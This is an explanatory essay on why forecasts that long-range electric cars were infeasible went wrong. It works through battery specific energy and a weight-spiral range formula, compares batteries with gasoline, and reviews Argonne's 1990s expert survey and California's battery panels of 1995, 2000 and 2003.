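# Why confident forecasts of technological infeasibility fail: battery range and electric cars

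## What driving range asks of a battery

A battery-electric car stores its energy in a rechargeable battery and drives its wheels with an electric motor. Such cars competed with gasoline cars at the start of the twentieth century and lost. *The Electric Car*, a book on battery, hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles, attributes the defeat to short range and slow refuelling. For decades afterwards, expert panels, official committees and carmakers judged that batteries could not give a car a useful range at an acceptable price. Such a judgement is an infeasibility forecast, a claim that a technology cannot reach a stated performance ever, by a given date, or at an acceptable cost. Lithium-ion batteries, which also power phones and laptops, later provided a useful range at an acceptable price, and cars that travel several hundred kilometres on a charge are now ordinary products.

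Doubters of long-range electric cars could point out that gasoline stores far more energy per kilogram than a battery does. A US gallon of gasoline holds 32.8 kilowatt-hours, according to *Method for Evaluating Vehicle Performance* (1995), a technical appendix from the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on technology. A gallon weighs about 2.8 kg, so a kilogram of gasoline holds close to 12,000 watt-hours. A kilogram of modern car battery holds about 160, which is about 75 times less. For the lead-acid batteries that earlier forecasters knew best, the factor was more than 300. The factor of 75 is correct, but long-range electric cars exist, so there must be an error in inferring from it that they were infeasible. Finding that error takes some arithmetic about weight and a few terms.

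A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousand watt-hours. Specific energy is the energy a battery stores per kilogram, measured in Wh/kg. Many sources loosely call it energy density, which strictly means energy per litre. A cell is a single battery unit, made of a positive and a negative electrode with an electrolyte between them. A pack is the whole assembly in the car, including casing, cooling and electronics, so it stores less energy per kilogram than its cells. Range is the distance a car travels on one full charge. It depends so much on speed, traffic and weather that a range figure means little unless you know which test produced it.

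Lead-acid, the old starter-battery chemistry, stores about 35 Wh/kg. Nickel-metal hydride (NiMH) was the leading advanced car battery of the 1990s. *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, 2000), a report to California's air-quality regulator, gives 65 to 70 Wh/kg for NiMH modules, the blocks of cells that manufacturers assemble into a pack, and 50 to 64 Wh/kg for the batteries in cars then on the road. Lithium-ion batteries have been on sale since 1991, and a whole pack today stores roughly 160 Wh/kg.

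### Range and weight

A bigger battery holds more energy but makes the car heavier. A heavier car needs a stronger frame, bigger brakes and a more powerful motor, which add more weight. The Office of Technology Assessment called this a weight spiral.

Suppose a car weighs 1,200 kg without its battery, and every kilogram of battery calls for another 0.3 kg of structure. Suppose also that the driver can use 90% of the battery's capacity, and that the car consumes 0.1 Wh per kilometre for each kilogram of its total weight. Write B for the weight of the pack in kilograms and s for its specific energy. Then:

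total weight = 1,200 + 1.3 × B

range in km = (0.9 × s × B) / (0.1 × total weight)

With a 400 kg pack, the car weighs 1,720 kg and uses 172 Wh per kilometre. A lead-acid pack of that weight stores 14 kWh, of which the driver can use 12.6 kWh, enough for 73 km. A NiMH pack of the same weight, at 67 Wh/kg, gives a range of 140 km, and a lithium-ion pack gives 335 km.

The obvious reply to a short range is to fit more batteries, and the formula gives the price of doing so.

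| Pack weight | Total weight of car | Lead-acid (35 Wh/kg) | NiMH (67 Wh/kg) | Lithium-ion (160 Wh/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 1,460 kg | 43 km | 83 km | 197 km |
| 400 kg | 1,720 kg | 73 km | 140 km | 335 km |
| 800 kg | 2,240 kg | 113 km | 215 km | 514 km |
| 1,600 kg | 3,280 kg | 154 km | 294 km | 702 km |
| no limit | no limit | about 240 km | about 460 km | about 1,100 km |

Doubling the mass of the pack always less than doubles the range, and the proportional gain shrinks each time. Going from 200 to 400 kg multiplies the range by about 1.7, the next doubling by about 1.5 and the one after that by about 1.4. As B grows, the car's other 1,200 kg becomes negligible, B nearly cancels out of the fraction, and the range approaches 0.9 × s / 0.13, or about 6.9 km for every Wh/kg. No quantity of batteries can take the car beyond that limit, because each added battery eventually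 uses nearly all its charge moving itself. Under these assumptions, a lead-acid car can never reach 300 km, while a NiMH car would need a pack of about 1,700 kg and a lithium-ion car one of about 340 kg.

The input numbers are round, but they have support from a nearly identical model that the Office of Technology Assessment built in 1995. It used 0.1 Wh per kilometre per kilogram as a representative value, after finding a range of 0.084 to 0.151 for six electric vehicles of the time on a city driving test. It assumed half a kilogram of knock-on weight per kilogram, where the example above has 0.3, so its ceiling was slightly lower, at 6 km per Wh/kg. In its worked example, a family car the size of a Ford Taurus needed 1,600 pounds of improved lead-acid battery, at 42 Wh/kg, to go 90 miles (about 150 km), and its total weight rose from 3,100 to 5,240 pounds. The useful range was only about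 70 miles, since lead-acid batteries wear out quickly if drivers run them below a fifth of their charge. The gain from a NiMH battery of 72 Wh/kg was more than proportional: 957 pounds of it gave 100 miles, in a car of 3,305 pounds.

Anderman and colleagues reached similar answers from the cars themselves. In 2000 they estimated that NiMH cars would go 75 to 100 miles (120 to 160 km) in real-world driving, and the formula's 140 km falls in the middle of that range. They estimated that a lead-acid car would need more than 1,200 kg of batteries, over half the weight of the car, to go 150 miles. If anything, that figure is too low. They put the capacity a NiMH car would need for the same distance at 45 kWh or more. Lead-acid batteries of that capacity weigh about 1,200 kg, and the car would need extra energy to carry the additional weight.

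The formula's biggest simplification is that it makes all of the car's energy consumption grow with weight, when air drag does not. In the Office of Technology Assessment's breakdown for a mid-size car, drag accounts for 18% of the energy needed at the wheels on the city test and 50% on the highway test. The formula therefore overstates how much a heavy pack increases consumption, especially at high speed, and its ceiling on range is too low for a car that is mostly battery by weight. The formula also leaves out speed, and drag per kilometre rises with the square of speed, so a car that achieves the predicted range in town can fall well short of it on a motorway.

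The physicist David MacKay included drag in his range calculation. His chapter *Cars II*, from the book *Sustainable Energy – without the hot air*, considers a light car of 740 kg with its occupants, travelling at about 50 km/h and stopping every 500 metres. With batteries of 40 Wh/kg, he too found a limit on range, but at about 500 km, roughly twice the limit in the table. Even 400 km required 2,000 kg of batteries. At 120 Wh/kg, 500 kg of batteries gave a range of 500 km, and MacKay concluded that modern batteries had solved the range problem.

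The ceiling on range varies by a factor of two depending on the car and speed assumed. But for any given car, speed and pack weight, doubling the battery's specific energy (Wh/kg) exactly doubles the range, because the car's total weight stays the same and so does its energy consumption, drag included.

Besides high specific energy, a car battery needs enough power for acceleration. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that, for a 100-mile range, a battery must supply at least 3.1 kW for each kWh it stores. NiMH batteries barely met this requirement. In winter the battery must also heat the cabin, because an electric car has no waste engine heat. A battery that meets all these demands can still cost too much or wear out too soon.

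### The comparison with gasoline

A gasoline car needs an engine to turn the fuel's energy into motion, and engines are both inefficient and heavy. *Comparing the Powertrain Energy Densities of Electric and Gasoline Vehicles* (Vijayagopal, Gallagher and colleagues, 2016) calls the usual comparison of fuel with battery an "incomplete analysis" for this reason. The paper instead compares what each kind of car must carry to travel 300 miles with a payload of about 300 pounds.

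The US government's fuel-economy website publishes a guide to these energy losses for each kind of car. *Where the Energy Goes* for gasoline vehicles puts the share of fuel energy that reaches the wheels in mixed driving at 16 to 25%. The electric-car version gives 65 to 69% of the energy drawn from the wall plug. That figure includes a 10% charging loss, which doesn't affect how far a full battery goes, so about 74% of the stored energy reaches the wheels. A watt-hour in the battery therefore delivers about three and a half times as much energy to the wheels as a watt-hour in the tank, which reduces the factor of 75 to about 21.

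Regenerative braking reduces gasoline's advantage. A gasoline car's brakes turn its motion into heat, while an electric car can run its motor as a generator as it slows down and put part of that energy back in the battery. In mixed driving, the recovered energy equals 22% of what the car draws from the plug. Counting that energy each time it reaches the wheels raises the electric car's total efficiency to between 87 and 91%, and gasoline's advantage falls to a factor of about 16. That factor is too low for long trips, where range matters most, because highway driving involves little braking and gasoline engines run at their most efficient there (22 to 30%). With the highway figures, the factor rises back to about 22. Early electric cars also recovered less energy than modern ones. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment found that regenerative braking typically added 8 to 10% to range,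 and 17 or 18% at most.

The comparison so far leaves out the weight of the machinery. Without it, gasoline has an advantage of about a factor of 20, which seems large enough to make electric cars infeasible.

The Office of Technology Assessment listed the Taurus's 105 kW engine, with its radiator, exhaust and catalyst, at 276 kg. Carriere, Hamilton and Morecraft (1982), in *Synthetic Fuels for Transportation*, a background paper on electric and hybrid vehicles, allowed 0.93 pounds per horsepower for a gearbox, clutch and axle, which would add about 60 kg. Fifty litres of gasoline and a tank add about 50 kg more, bringing the total to roughly 385 kg. At 27.7 miles per gallon, the figure given for a mid-size car of the period, the gasoline car can travel about 590 km on that fuel.

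An electric motor can be smaller than the engine it replaces, by about 20% in peak power, and still match it at low and middling speeds. With its controller it weighs 1.0 to 1.2 kg per kW, so about 90 kg in this case. Give the electric car the same 60 kg of gearbox and axle, although a simple reduction gear will do, and add the 400 kg lithium-ion pack. That makes 550 kg, for 335 km. (Taking the gasoline equipment out of a 1,400 kg Taurus and putting in the motor and gears leaves a car of about 1,170 kg, close to the 1,200 kg in the formula.)

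The electric car therefore carries about two and a half times as much weight per kilometre of range as the gasoline car, down from the starting figure of 75 times. The calculation is rough and compares a 1990s engine with a modern battery, but no plausible correction would raise the ratio back to 75.

The factor of two and a half also varies with range. Most of the gasoline car's weight is in the engine, which weighs the same whatever the range, so another 590 km adds only 50 kg of fuel and tank. To double its 335 km range, the electric car would need a pack of about 1,400 kg. Gasoline's advantage is therefore modest at the distances most drivers want, but becomes enormous at longer distances that few of them want. Vijayagopal and colleagues still found a gap when they measured it, but as Green Car Reports summarised their findings, some electric cars would approach gasoline by 2045 if the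 whole powertrain is counted.

Some earlier engineers compared batteries with gasoline correctly. Carriere and colleagues likened a 1970s car battery to a gasoline tank that weighed over 1,000 pounds, cost over $1,000, needed replacing every 10,000 miles and held 2 gallons. A thousand pounds of those batteries stored about 14 kWh, the energy in less than half a gallon of gasoline. The figure of 2 gallons is higher because it allows for the inefficiency of a gasoline engine. Their estimate of about 40 miles of range was right for the batteries they had.

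The pessimists were right, and still are, that lead-acid batteries cannot power a long-range car. Hardy (1985), in *Advanced Vehicle Systems Assessment*, a Jet Propulsion Laboratory study for the US Department of Energy, projected 38 to 45 Wh/kg for the lead-acid batteries of the 1990s, and 50 for a more advanced design. At 50 Wh/kg, the formula gives a range of 105 km for a 400 kg pack. A forecast of lead-acid's future performance could have been off by 40% without changing the conclusion about the car.

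The argument made two errors. The first was to expect batteries to match gasoline per kilogram, when an electric car only has to go far enough. The requirement, meaning the performance that a forecaster says the technology must reach to count as feasible, comes from rearranging the formula. Driving 300 km on a 400 kg pack takes about 143 Wh/kg, a little over 1% of the figure for gasoline. People in the industry knew this. Around 1990 a technical team drawn mainly from the US carmakers worked out what a battery would need for an electric car to rival an ordinary family sedan, and Anderman and colleagues report the team's long-term target as 150 to 200 Wh/kg. The second error was to draw conclusions about batteries in general from the ones on sale. The weight spiral describes what happens at a given specific energy, so it can't be used to predict what specific energy chemists will reach.

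### Four claims that sound alike

When someone says a technology is infeasible, they may mean that a hard limit makes it impossible, that nobody knows how to do it, that it would cost too much, or that it won't arrive by a certain date. These claims need different evidence, and different events would refute them.

A hard limit is a bound that physics or mathematics sets on every possible design, not just the designs now known. For example, MacKay's chapter explains that a new car of the same shape could not use a hundred times less energy and still travel at 70 mph. At that speed most of the energy goes into stirring up air, and neither better materials nor a better engine changes how much air is in the way. No invention can get around this limit as long as the shape and speed stay the same. The comparison of batteries with gasoline sets no such limit, because it is a ratio between two substances,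 one of which could be replaced.

Claims that nobody knows a route are much weaker, although the people making them often feel just as sure. Hardy's study projected the performance of nine battery chemistries for the 1990s. The best on paper was aluminium-air, at 158 Wh/kg but with an energy efficiency of only 18%. Next came sodium-sulfur, at 73 to 121 Wh/kg. A careful reader in 1985 could have found nothing practical on the list that reached 150 Wh/kg. Lithium-ion, which went on sale six years later, was not on it. The list was a reasonable survey of what battery developers were working on for cars, but very weak evidence about what chemistry allows.

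Cost is different again, because it depends on how much of the thing people make. The usual measure for car batteries is the pack price, the price of a complete pack per kilowatt-hour of capacity. For many manufactured goods, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern known as the learning curve or Wright's law:

cost = first-unit cost × (cumulative output)^(−b)

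learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

The exponent b determines how steep the curve is, and the learning rate expresses that steepness as the percentage saved per doubling. If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. A product whose first unit costs $1,000 then costs $800 at the second unit, $640 at the fourth and about $107 at the 1,024th, after ten doublings. The formula doesn't include time, so ten doublings might take five years or fifty, depending on whether anyone buys the early, expensive units. Calling a product "too expensive" is therefore partly a prediction about customers and governments, and also a claim about the rival product. Anderman and colleagues derived the price at which a battery would pay for itself from the price of gasoline, and that target would have risen a good deal if the gasoline price had doubled.

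A forecast can be correct for the period it covers and still mislead readers who forget that period. In 1995, in a chapter about the following 10 to 20 years, the Office of Technology Assessment called battery cars "certain to have a more limited range" than conventional ones. That forecast doesn't cover later years or whether a more limited range might be enough.

In practice, people mix these claims together. Anderman and colleagues wrote that battery costs would fall substantially below their projections only with major advances or breakthroughs, which they thought unlikely in the next 6 to 8 years. This was a careful claim about cost over a limited period, but it becomes much stronger if a reader remembers only that the experts found batteries too expensive. Sometimes the experts themselves use stronger language. On his book's blog, MacKay (2009) replied to a reader who had suggested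 that electric air travel was out "for now". He agreed that it was "impossible" over long distances, since the aircraft would have to land and recharge every 50 miles or so. That figure was based on the batteries of 2009, so it doesn't establish whether a better battery could ever carry an airliner across an ocean.

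## The 1997 survey of experts: range nearly right, batteries wrong

Hardy's 1985 list of car batteries left out lithium-ion, which was not yet on sale. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre near Chicago, also left it out of the ten battery types it listed for a 1994 expert survey, although lithium-ion had by then been on sale for three years. The survey still produced a good forecast of the range of electric cars in 2020. In *Batteries for Electric Drive Vehicles*, Vyas, Ng and colleagues (1997) compared the experts' answers about cars with their answers about batteries and found them inconsistent.

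### Who answered, and how

Argonne used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see the pooled answers, and then answer again. Respondents stay anonymous, so they can be pessimistic without anyone holding it against them. Ng, Anderson and colleagues describe the procedure in *The Prospects for Electric and Hybrid Electric Vehicles* (1996). Because Argonne did research on electric cars itself and might have seemed to have a stake in the outcome, the Society of Automotive Engineers chose the experts, handled the mailing and removed the names. The first round ended in autumn 1994 with 191 respondents. Each then received the first-round results, with histograms and comments, and by summer 1995 the second round had produced 93 valid responses.

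Of those 93 people, 44 worked in industry (21 of them for carmakers), 13 in government and 9 in universities. The other 27 came from groups such as private research organisations and potential suppliers. Only one respondent was listed under the battery industry. The Society had picked people from its membership database, where members describe their own expertise.

The second-round forecasts were mostly more pessimistic than the first, especially for the year 2000. Some respondents may have changed their minds, but about half of the original group had dropped out, so the shift could also reflect who stayed. Anonymity did not fully prevent respondents from influencing each other. One run of consecutively numbered questionnaires contained identical answers, and Argonne kept them, assuming that colleagues at one institution had agreed on a response.

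### How the car forecasts turned out

The mean forecast for an electric car's range in 2020 was 358 km, and the median was 350 km. Argonne also averaged the answers on each side of the median, which gave 465 km for the optimists and 250 km for the pessimists.

The official US range figure is the rating on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) label. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Median Driving Range of All-Electric Vehicles Tops 250 Miles* (2021) covers every electric model from the 2020 model year, and InsideEVs' *The Median Range Of Fully Electric Vehicles Exceeded 250 Miles In 2020* gives the median as 259 miles (417 km). The Chevrolet Bolt, a small hatchback, had that same rating, so it is a convenient car to check the survey against. Its weight, power and price below are rounded from the manufacturer's figures.

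| | Mean forecast for 2020 | Chevrolet Bolt, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 358 km | 417 km |
| Curb weight (empty car with battery) | 1,222 kg | about 1,620 kg |
| Motor power | 99 kW | 150 kW |
| Seats | 5 | 5 |
| Price, in dollars of the year of sale | $35,703 | about $37,000 |

The range forecast was 14% too low. EVStatistics' *Mean and Median EPA Range for BEVs Available in the US 2013-2020* (2021) puts the average range of the models on offer at about 250 miles (402 km), and the forecast was 11% below that. These figures count each model once, regardless of sales. CleanTechnica's *New US Electric Vehicles Now Have 250-Mile Median Driving Range* (2021) points out that the median car sold surely went further, because Tesla dominated the market. The true error was therefore probably somewhat larger, but still small for a forecast made 25 years ahead.

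The forecast for 2010 was much worse. The experts expected a range of 270 km by then, and even the pessimists expected 199 km. The U.S. Department of Energy's *In Model Year 2021 the Electric Vehicle with the Longest Range* (2022) lists four models for 2011, with a median range of 68 miles (109 km) and a maximum of 94 miles (151 km). Someone scoring the survey in 2011 would have concluded that the experts were far too optimistic about batteries. The experts had forecast an almost steady gain of about 90 km per decade, but most of the real gain came after 2011.

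The figure of 358 km also looks more exact than the answers behind it. The questionnaire offered bands of values for the cars' attributes, which discouraged extreme answers. The most common and median answers on range all fall at 150, 250 or 350 km, so the bands were probably 100 km wide. The survey papers don't specify a driving test for the range, and a different test could easily change the result by more than the 14% error.

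The weight forecast was wrong. The experts expected electric cars to become over 300 kg lighter between 2000 and 2020. The Bolt weighed about 400 kg more than they predicted, and Tesla's Model 3 weighed between 1,600 and 1,850 kg depending on the version. Vyas and colleagues had warned that such light cars would need a lot of aluminium and plastic, at extra cost. Carmakers instead got range by putting big batteries in heavy cars.

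The price forecast came within about 4% of the Bolt and 6% of the cheapest Model 3, which cost about $38,000. The average buyer paid over $50,000, because so many of the electric cars sold were expensive. The match is also partly luck, since a price in 2020 dollars includes a guess about a quarter-century of inflation. The price gap between electric and gasoline cars is a fairer test. The experts expected a gasoline car to cost $30,336 in 2020, so they put the premium for an electric car at 18%. A gasoline hatchback of the Bolt's size cost roughly $20,000, which makes the real premium more like 80%.

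The experts were also too optimistic about sales. On average, they forecast that electric cars would make up 7.5% of the new-vehicle market in 2020. Electric cars made up about 2% of US passenger-vehicle sales that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *To hit Biden’s emissions goals, America needs more EVs — and fast* (2021).

### The ten batteries

The battery section asked for the values that each type could achieve in 2000, 2010 and 2020. Specific power, the power a battery can deliver per kilogram, matters here as well as specific energy, because it determines how heavy a pack must be to accelerate the car properly. These were the mean answers for 2020:

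| Battery type | People answering | Specific energy (Wh/kg) | Specific power (W/kg) | Price ($/kWh, 2020 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid | 54 | 48 | 214 | 184 |
| Nickel-iron | 22 | 58 | 152 | 448 |
| Nickel-cadmium | 43 | 62 | 209 | 492 |
| Nickel-zinc | 20 | 74 | 214 | 548 |
| Zinc-bromide | 21 | 79 | 124 | 523 |
| NiMH | 42 | 89 | 203 | 382 |
| Sodium-sulfur | 39 | 107 | 160 | 318 |
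| Lithium iron disulfide | 32 | 138 | 269 | 622 |
| Zinc-air | 27 | 146 | 122 | 339 |
| Lithium polymer | 41 | 172 | 193 | 296 |

(The second column counts answers on specific energy. For some types slightly fewer people gave a power or a price.)

The survey's list of batteries left out lithium-ion, which became the dominant type. By the end of 2019, carmakers had put over 60 million kWh of lithium-ion batteries into US plug-in cars, according to Argonne's *Assessment of Light-Duty Plug-in Electric Vehicles in the United States, 2010 – 2019*. Many people could have noticed the omission. Argonne's staff drafted the questionnaire, a committee of 25 people at the Society of Automotive Engineers reviewed it, and Argonne tested it before the first mailing. Ng and colleagues report that no respondent supplied data on any unlisted battery type. The omission was avoidable, since a panel advising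 California's air regulator covered lithium-ion in its December 1995 report.

Lithium polymer was the battery on the list most similar to lithium-ion. In car-battery research of the 1990s, the name usually meant a cell with a lithium-metal negative electrode and a solid plastic electrolyte, which had to be kept warm to work. A lithium-ion cell normally has a graphite negative electrode and a liquid electrolyte. In both, lithium ions carry the charge between the electrodes. But the survey papers don't define the term, and some respondents may have been thinking of a lithium-ion cell with a plastic electrolyte, which was also in development by then. On a generous reading, the experts picked the right family of batteries but the wrong type. Lithium-metal polymer batteries were later used in the Bluecar, which the French company Bolloré launched in 2011, but in few other cars.

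The survey looks better still on lithium polymer. The Bolt's pack holds 66 kWh and weighs about 430 kg, or roughly 153 Wh/kg, so the forecast of 172 was only a little too high. This treats 172 as a figure for a whole pack, as Vyas and colleagues did. If the respondents meant single cells, their forecast was too low, since good lithium-ion cells stored about 250 Wh/kg by 2020. The price forecast was further off, as packs in 2020 cost less than half the mean forecast of $296 per kWh. The experts disagreed widely on price, with the middle half of their answers running from $125 to $500. The most common answer, $125, was much closer to the actual price than the mean was.

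### Why the two sets of answers clashed

Of the 93 experts, 92 gave a forecast for range. Depending on the battery, only 22% to 59% answered the questions about it, and many of those who skipped them said they lacked the expertise. So the forecasts for cars came largely from people who did not say which battery the cars would use.

Vyas and colleagues checked whether the batteries could meet the forecasts for the cars. They worked out how heavy a pack had to be to supply the forecast motor power, then used that weight to calculate its energy, cost and range. For 2020, a sodium-sulfur pack supplying 99.2 kW at 160 W/kg would weigh 620 kg. At 107 Wh/kg, it would store about 66 kWh, enough for 360 km, which just meets the range forecast. At $318 per kWh, it would cost about $21,100. That leaves about $14,600 of the forecast $35,703 price for the rest of the car, less than half of what the experts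 expected a whole gasoline car to cost. The pack would also take up half of the car's forecast weight, leaving 600 kg for everything else.

Sodium-sulfur was the cheapest of the three types that could reach 358 km on this calculation. A lithium polymer pack would have gone 520 km, but it would have cost $26,040, leaving under $10,000 for the rest of the car. Vyas and colleagues concluded that the forecast prices and weights would be hard to achieve with the forecast batteries. They suspected that people who knew cars but not batteries had shaped the averages for the cars.

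Much of the clash came from specific power. The lithium polymer pack could shrink to 314 kg and about 54 kWh if it only had to provide 358 km of range, and its price would fall to about $16,000, but it would supply only 61 kW, too little for the car the experts described. The Bolt's 430 kg lithium-ion pack supplied 150 kW, or about 350 W/kg, well above the mean forecast for any of the ten types. With lithium-ion, carmakers could therefore size the pack for range and get enough power without adding weight.

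The 1997 paper's pessimistic conclusion was about cost, and it also depended heavily on how long the experts expected batteries to last. They expected fuel and maintenance in 2020 to cost 8.9 cents per kilometre for an electric car and 10.4 cents for a gasoline car. But they gave lithium polymer a life of about eight years, or 145,000 km, so Vyas and colleagues added the cost of replacement packs, at least 6.8 cents per kilometre for a car with the forecast range. That turned the electric car's small advantage into a large disadvantage, and they projected that gasoline cars would keep a clear cost advantage through 2020. By 2020 carmakers commonly guaranteed their packs for eight years or 160,000 km, so the warranty alone covered about as much driving as the experts had expected from the battery's entire life.

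### Right about the goal, wrong about the route

The car experts may have been nearly right about range without knowing anything the battery experts didn't. Vyas and colleagues refer to the answers about cars as "desired" characteristics, and the respondents had ranked range as the most important attribute for selling an electric car, so some of them may have written down the range that buyers would insist on. If so, they were right because carmakers built what buyers wanted once a battery allowed it, and their forecast was never much evidence that such a battery would come. Still, anyone who rejected the range forecast because no listed battery could deliver it at the right price would have been further from the truth.

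A closed list of battery types biases a forecast towards infeasibility. An electric car needs only one battery that works, so a judgement of feasibility depends on the best battery considered. Leaving a type off the list can lower that best value but cannot raise it. More careful estimates for the ten listed types would not have removed this bias.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because the best of ten uncertain estimates tends to be too high. The experts expected zinc-air to reach 146 Wh/kg, enough for a pack with a range of 570 km, the longest of all, but zinc-air never became an ordinary car battery. In this survey the two errors nearly cancelled for specific energy, because lithium polymer was a good proxy for the missing type. They didn't cancel for power, price or battery life, the estimates that made the car look unaffordable.

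In spring 1998, Argonne sent a short questionnaire about hybrid cars to about 180 participants in the earlier rounds, and 41 replied, according to *The Prospects for Hybrid Electric Vehicles, 2005-2020* (Ng, Vyas and Santini, 1999). This time the list had three batteries: lead-acid, NiMH and lithium-ion. Of the 18 people who named the likeliest hybrid battery for 2020, 14 chose lithium-ion. Their mean forecast for it was 145 Wh/kg at $306 per kWh, close to what the earlier survey had predicted for lithium polymer. The addition of lithium-ion to the list can't fully explain the improved answers, because three or four years of progress had passed and lithium polymer was no longer an option. The respondents were still not reliable judges of technology in general. In the same survey, 27 of 36 expected the best-selling hybrid of 2020 to get its power from a fuel cell, a device that generates electricity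 from a fuel such as hydrogen, but the hybrids that sold in large numbers that year all had gasoline engines.

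## California's battery panels of 1995, 2000 and 2003

More depended on California's battery forecasts than on Argonne's survey. The state had already ordered carmakers to sell electric cars by a fixed date, and its regulators needed to know whether the batteries would be ready. They commissioned reviews that appeared in 1995, 2000 and 2003. The reviewers were right about the near term each time, but their estimates of how low the cost of car batteries could fall in mass production were too high by a factor of two and a half to three.

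### The rule and the first panel

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, adopted its zero-emission vehicle rule. Carmakers that sold at least 35,000 vehicles a year had to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of their California sales in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% from 2003, according to *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle* (Eisler, 2021), a history that draws on the private papers of people involved. The board did not specify a technology, but in 1990 only a battery-electric car could practically comply.

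The federal government had been threatening to withhold highway money unless California cleaned up its air. In January 1990 General Motors (GM) had also shown the Impact, an electric two-seater that its chairman called "producible", and many accounts credit this car with persuading the regulators. But a concept car needs only one battery, and that battery can be expensive. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in 1998 that the technology to satisfy the rule had not existed in 1991 and that there had been "no obvious path to it". The rule was therefore itself a forecast that the technology would be feasible by a set date.

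In 1995, three years before the first deadline, the California Air Resources Board appointed four outside experts to evaluate battery technology. The board gave them 30 days to visit battery and vehicle makers and promised an "unbiased assessment" (*ARB Convenes Independent Panel to Evaluate Battery Technology*). None of the four worked for a carmaker. But one of them, Fritz Kalhammer, who later chaired the 2000 panel, was a vice-president at the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the electric utilities, which stood to gain from electric cars.

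The panel reported in December 1995. Anderman and colleagues later summarised its conclusion that even the leading advanced batteries were unlikely to reach the market before 2000 or 2001, assuming everything went well and battery makers committed to factories by 1998 or 1999. In 1996 the board dropped the quotas for 1998 and 2001 but kept the 10% quota for 2003. According to Kalhammer (1999), in *Batteries for Electric and Hybrid Vehicles*, the panel's conclusion was one of the factors in that decision.

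The board was more hopeful about the same findings than the carmakers were. Current EVents (1996), a newsletter for electric-car enthusiasts, reported that the board expected batteries to be ready by 2001, once they were in production and in wide trials. Carmakers would have to provide the test cars and an early market. The six largest suppliers of the California market signed agreements to do so, and by mid-2000 more than 1,400 cars with advanced batteries were on the road, most of them using NiMH.

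### What the 2000 panel did

The board's second panel, made up of Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, had to judge whether batteries could make electric cars acceptable to large numbers of drivers in 2003 or soon after. The panel sent questionnaires to battery developers and the six carmakers, then visited them in North America, Europe and Japan. Nearly all the companies gave the panel confidential technical and business information, which it used to reach its judgement but did not publish. The companies also checked drafts for accuracy.

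The panel considered only batteries that had at least reached a laboratory pilot line and might be on sale within three to five years. That was sensible for a 2003 deadline, because the panel's timetable allowed about ten years to get from a basic cell design to volume production.

NiMH was the most mature candidate. It had a realistic prospect of lasting 100,000 miles, but at 65 to 70 Wh/kg it could take a typical car only 75 to 100 miles on a charge. The panel thought large gains unlikely because the alloy in the negative electrode made up less than 30% of the cell's weight. One developer hoped for better results from a new alloy, but even if it held 50% more charge, the cell's specific energy would rise by only about 15%.

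The French company SAFT had a lithium-ion module that stored 138 Wh/kg, not far below the 143 Wh/kg that a 400 kg pack needs for 300 km in the formula given earlier, though a whole pack would have stored somewhat less per kilogram than the module. So in 2000 specific energy was no longer the main objection to lithium-ion. The bigger problems were that most lithium-ion car batteries lasted only two to four years, some failed the tests for overcharging and crushing, and small batches cost around $2,000 per kWh. Toyota considered lithium-ion five to ten years behind NiMH.

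To judge whether a battery was too expensive, the panel needed an acceptable price. It assumed that an electric car without its battery would cost as much as a complete gasoline car, so fuel savings had to pay for the battery. At $1.33 a gallon and 24 miles per gallon, gasoline cost 5.5 cents a mile. Electricity at 5 cents per kWh cost about 1.6 to 2.3 cents a mile, depending on the car. The savings over ten years had a present value of $3,500 to $4,000, or about $5,000 if nearly every assumption favoured the electric car.

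A NiMH pack of about 30 kWh would cost $9,500 to $13,000 if a factory made 10,000 to 20,000 a year, roughly the volume needed to meet the 2003 quota. At more than 100,000 a year, it would cost $7,000 to $9,000. The panel concluded that advanced batteries would be $7,000 to $9,000 too expensive in the near term and about $5,000 too expensive in mass production.

The verdict that the battery was far too expensive depended heavily on American fuel prices. When the panel used Western European prices in the same calculation, the acceptable cost rose to about $6,700, slightly below its lowest estimate for a mass-produced pack.

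### How the forecasts turned out

The panel was right about 2003. No carmaker had a battery that year that met the panel's requirements for range, life and cost, and GM had given up on the EV1, the production version of the Impact. The panel was also right that large cost cuts were unlikely for six to eight years, or until 2006 to 2008. Tesla's lithium-ion sports car cost about $100,000 when it went on sale in 2008.

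The board kept the rule after a review in September 2000, but in 2001 it cut the share that had to come from pure zero-emission cars to 2% and let carmakers meet the rest of the 10% requirement with hybrids and very clean gasoline cars. Carmakers sued, and a federal court blocked the rule in 2002. In 2003 the board moved the start to 2005 and let carmakers choose to build a small number of fuel-cell cars. It's hard to say how much the 2000 panel's findings contributed to these changes, since the lawsuit and the promise of fuel cells also gave the board reasons to relax the rule.

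Before the 2003 changes, the board asked one panel member, Anderman, for an update. His *Brief Assessment of Improvements in EV Battery Technology* drew on more than fifty site visits from the previous two years and a short survey that six developers answered. He found that the main conclusions of 2000 still held. Lithium-ion was improving quickly, but at a million packs a year its price would still be about $250 to $300 per kWh.

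These estimates are in dollars of different years, so the table converts them to 2020 dollars using the US consumer price index, which rose about 50% from 2000 to 2020 and about 41% from 2003 to 2020.

| Estimate | Packs per year | Original dollars per kWh | 2020 dollars per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable battery cost, favourable assumptions (panel, 2000) | – | $120–180 | $180–270 |
| NiMH pack, low estimate (panel, 2000) | 100,000 | $265 | $400 |
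| Lithium-ion module, low estimate (panel, 2000) | 100,000 | $270 | $405 |
| Lithium-ion module (SAFT, 2000) | 100,000 | $175 | $265 |
| Lithium-ion pack (Anderman, 2003) | 1,000,000 | $250–300 | $350–420 |

The average lithium-ion pack cost about $140 per kWh in 2020, well under half of what Anderman expected and little more than half of SAFT's projection, which the panel had dismissed as highly optimistic. The managers of the carmakers' battery consortium had told the panel that nobody had made a credible case for a cost below $175 per kWh.

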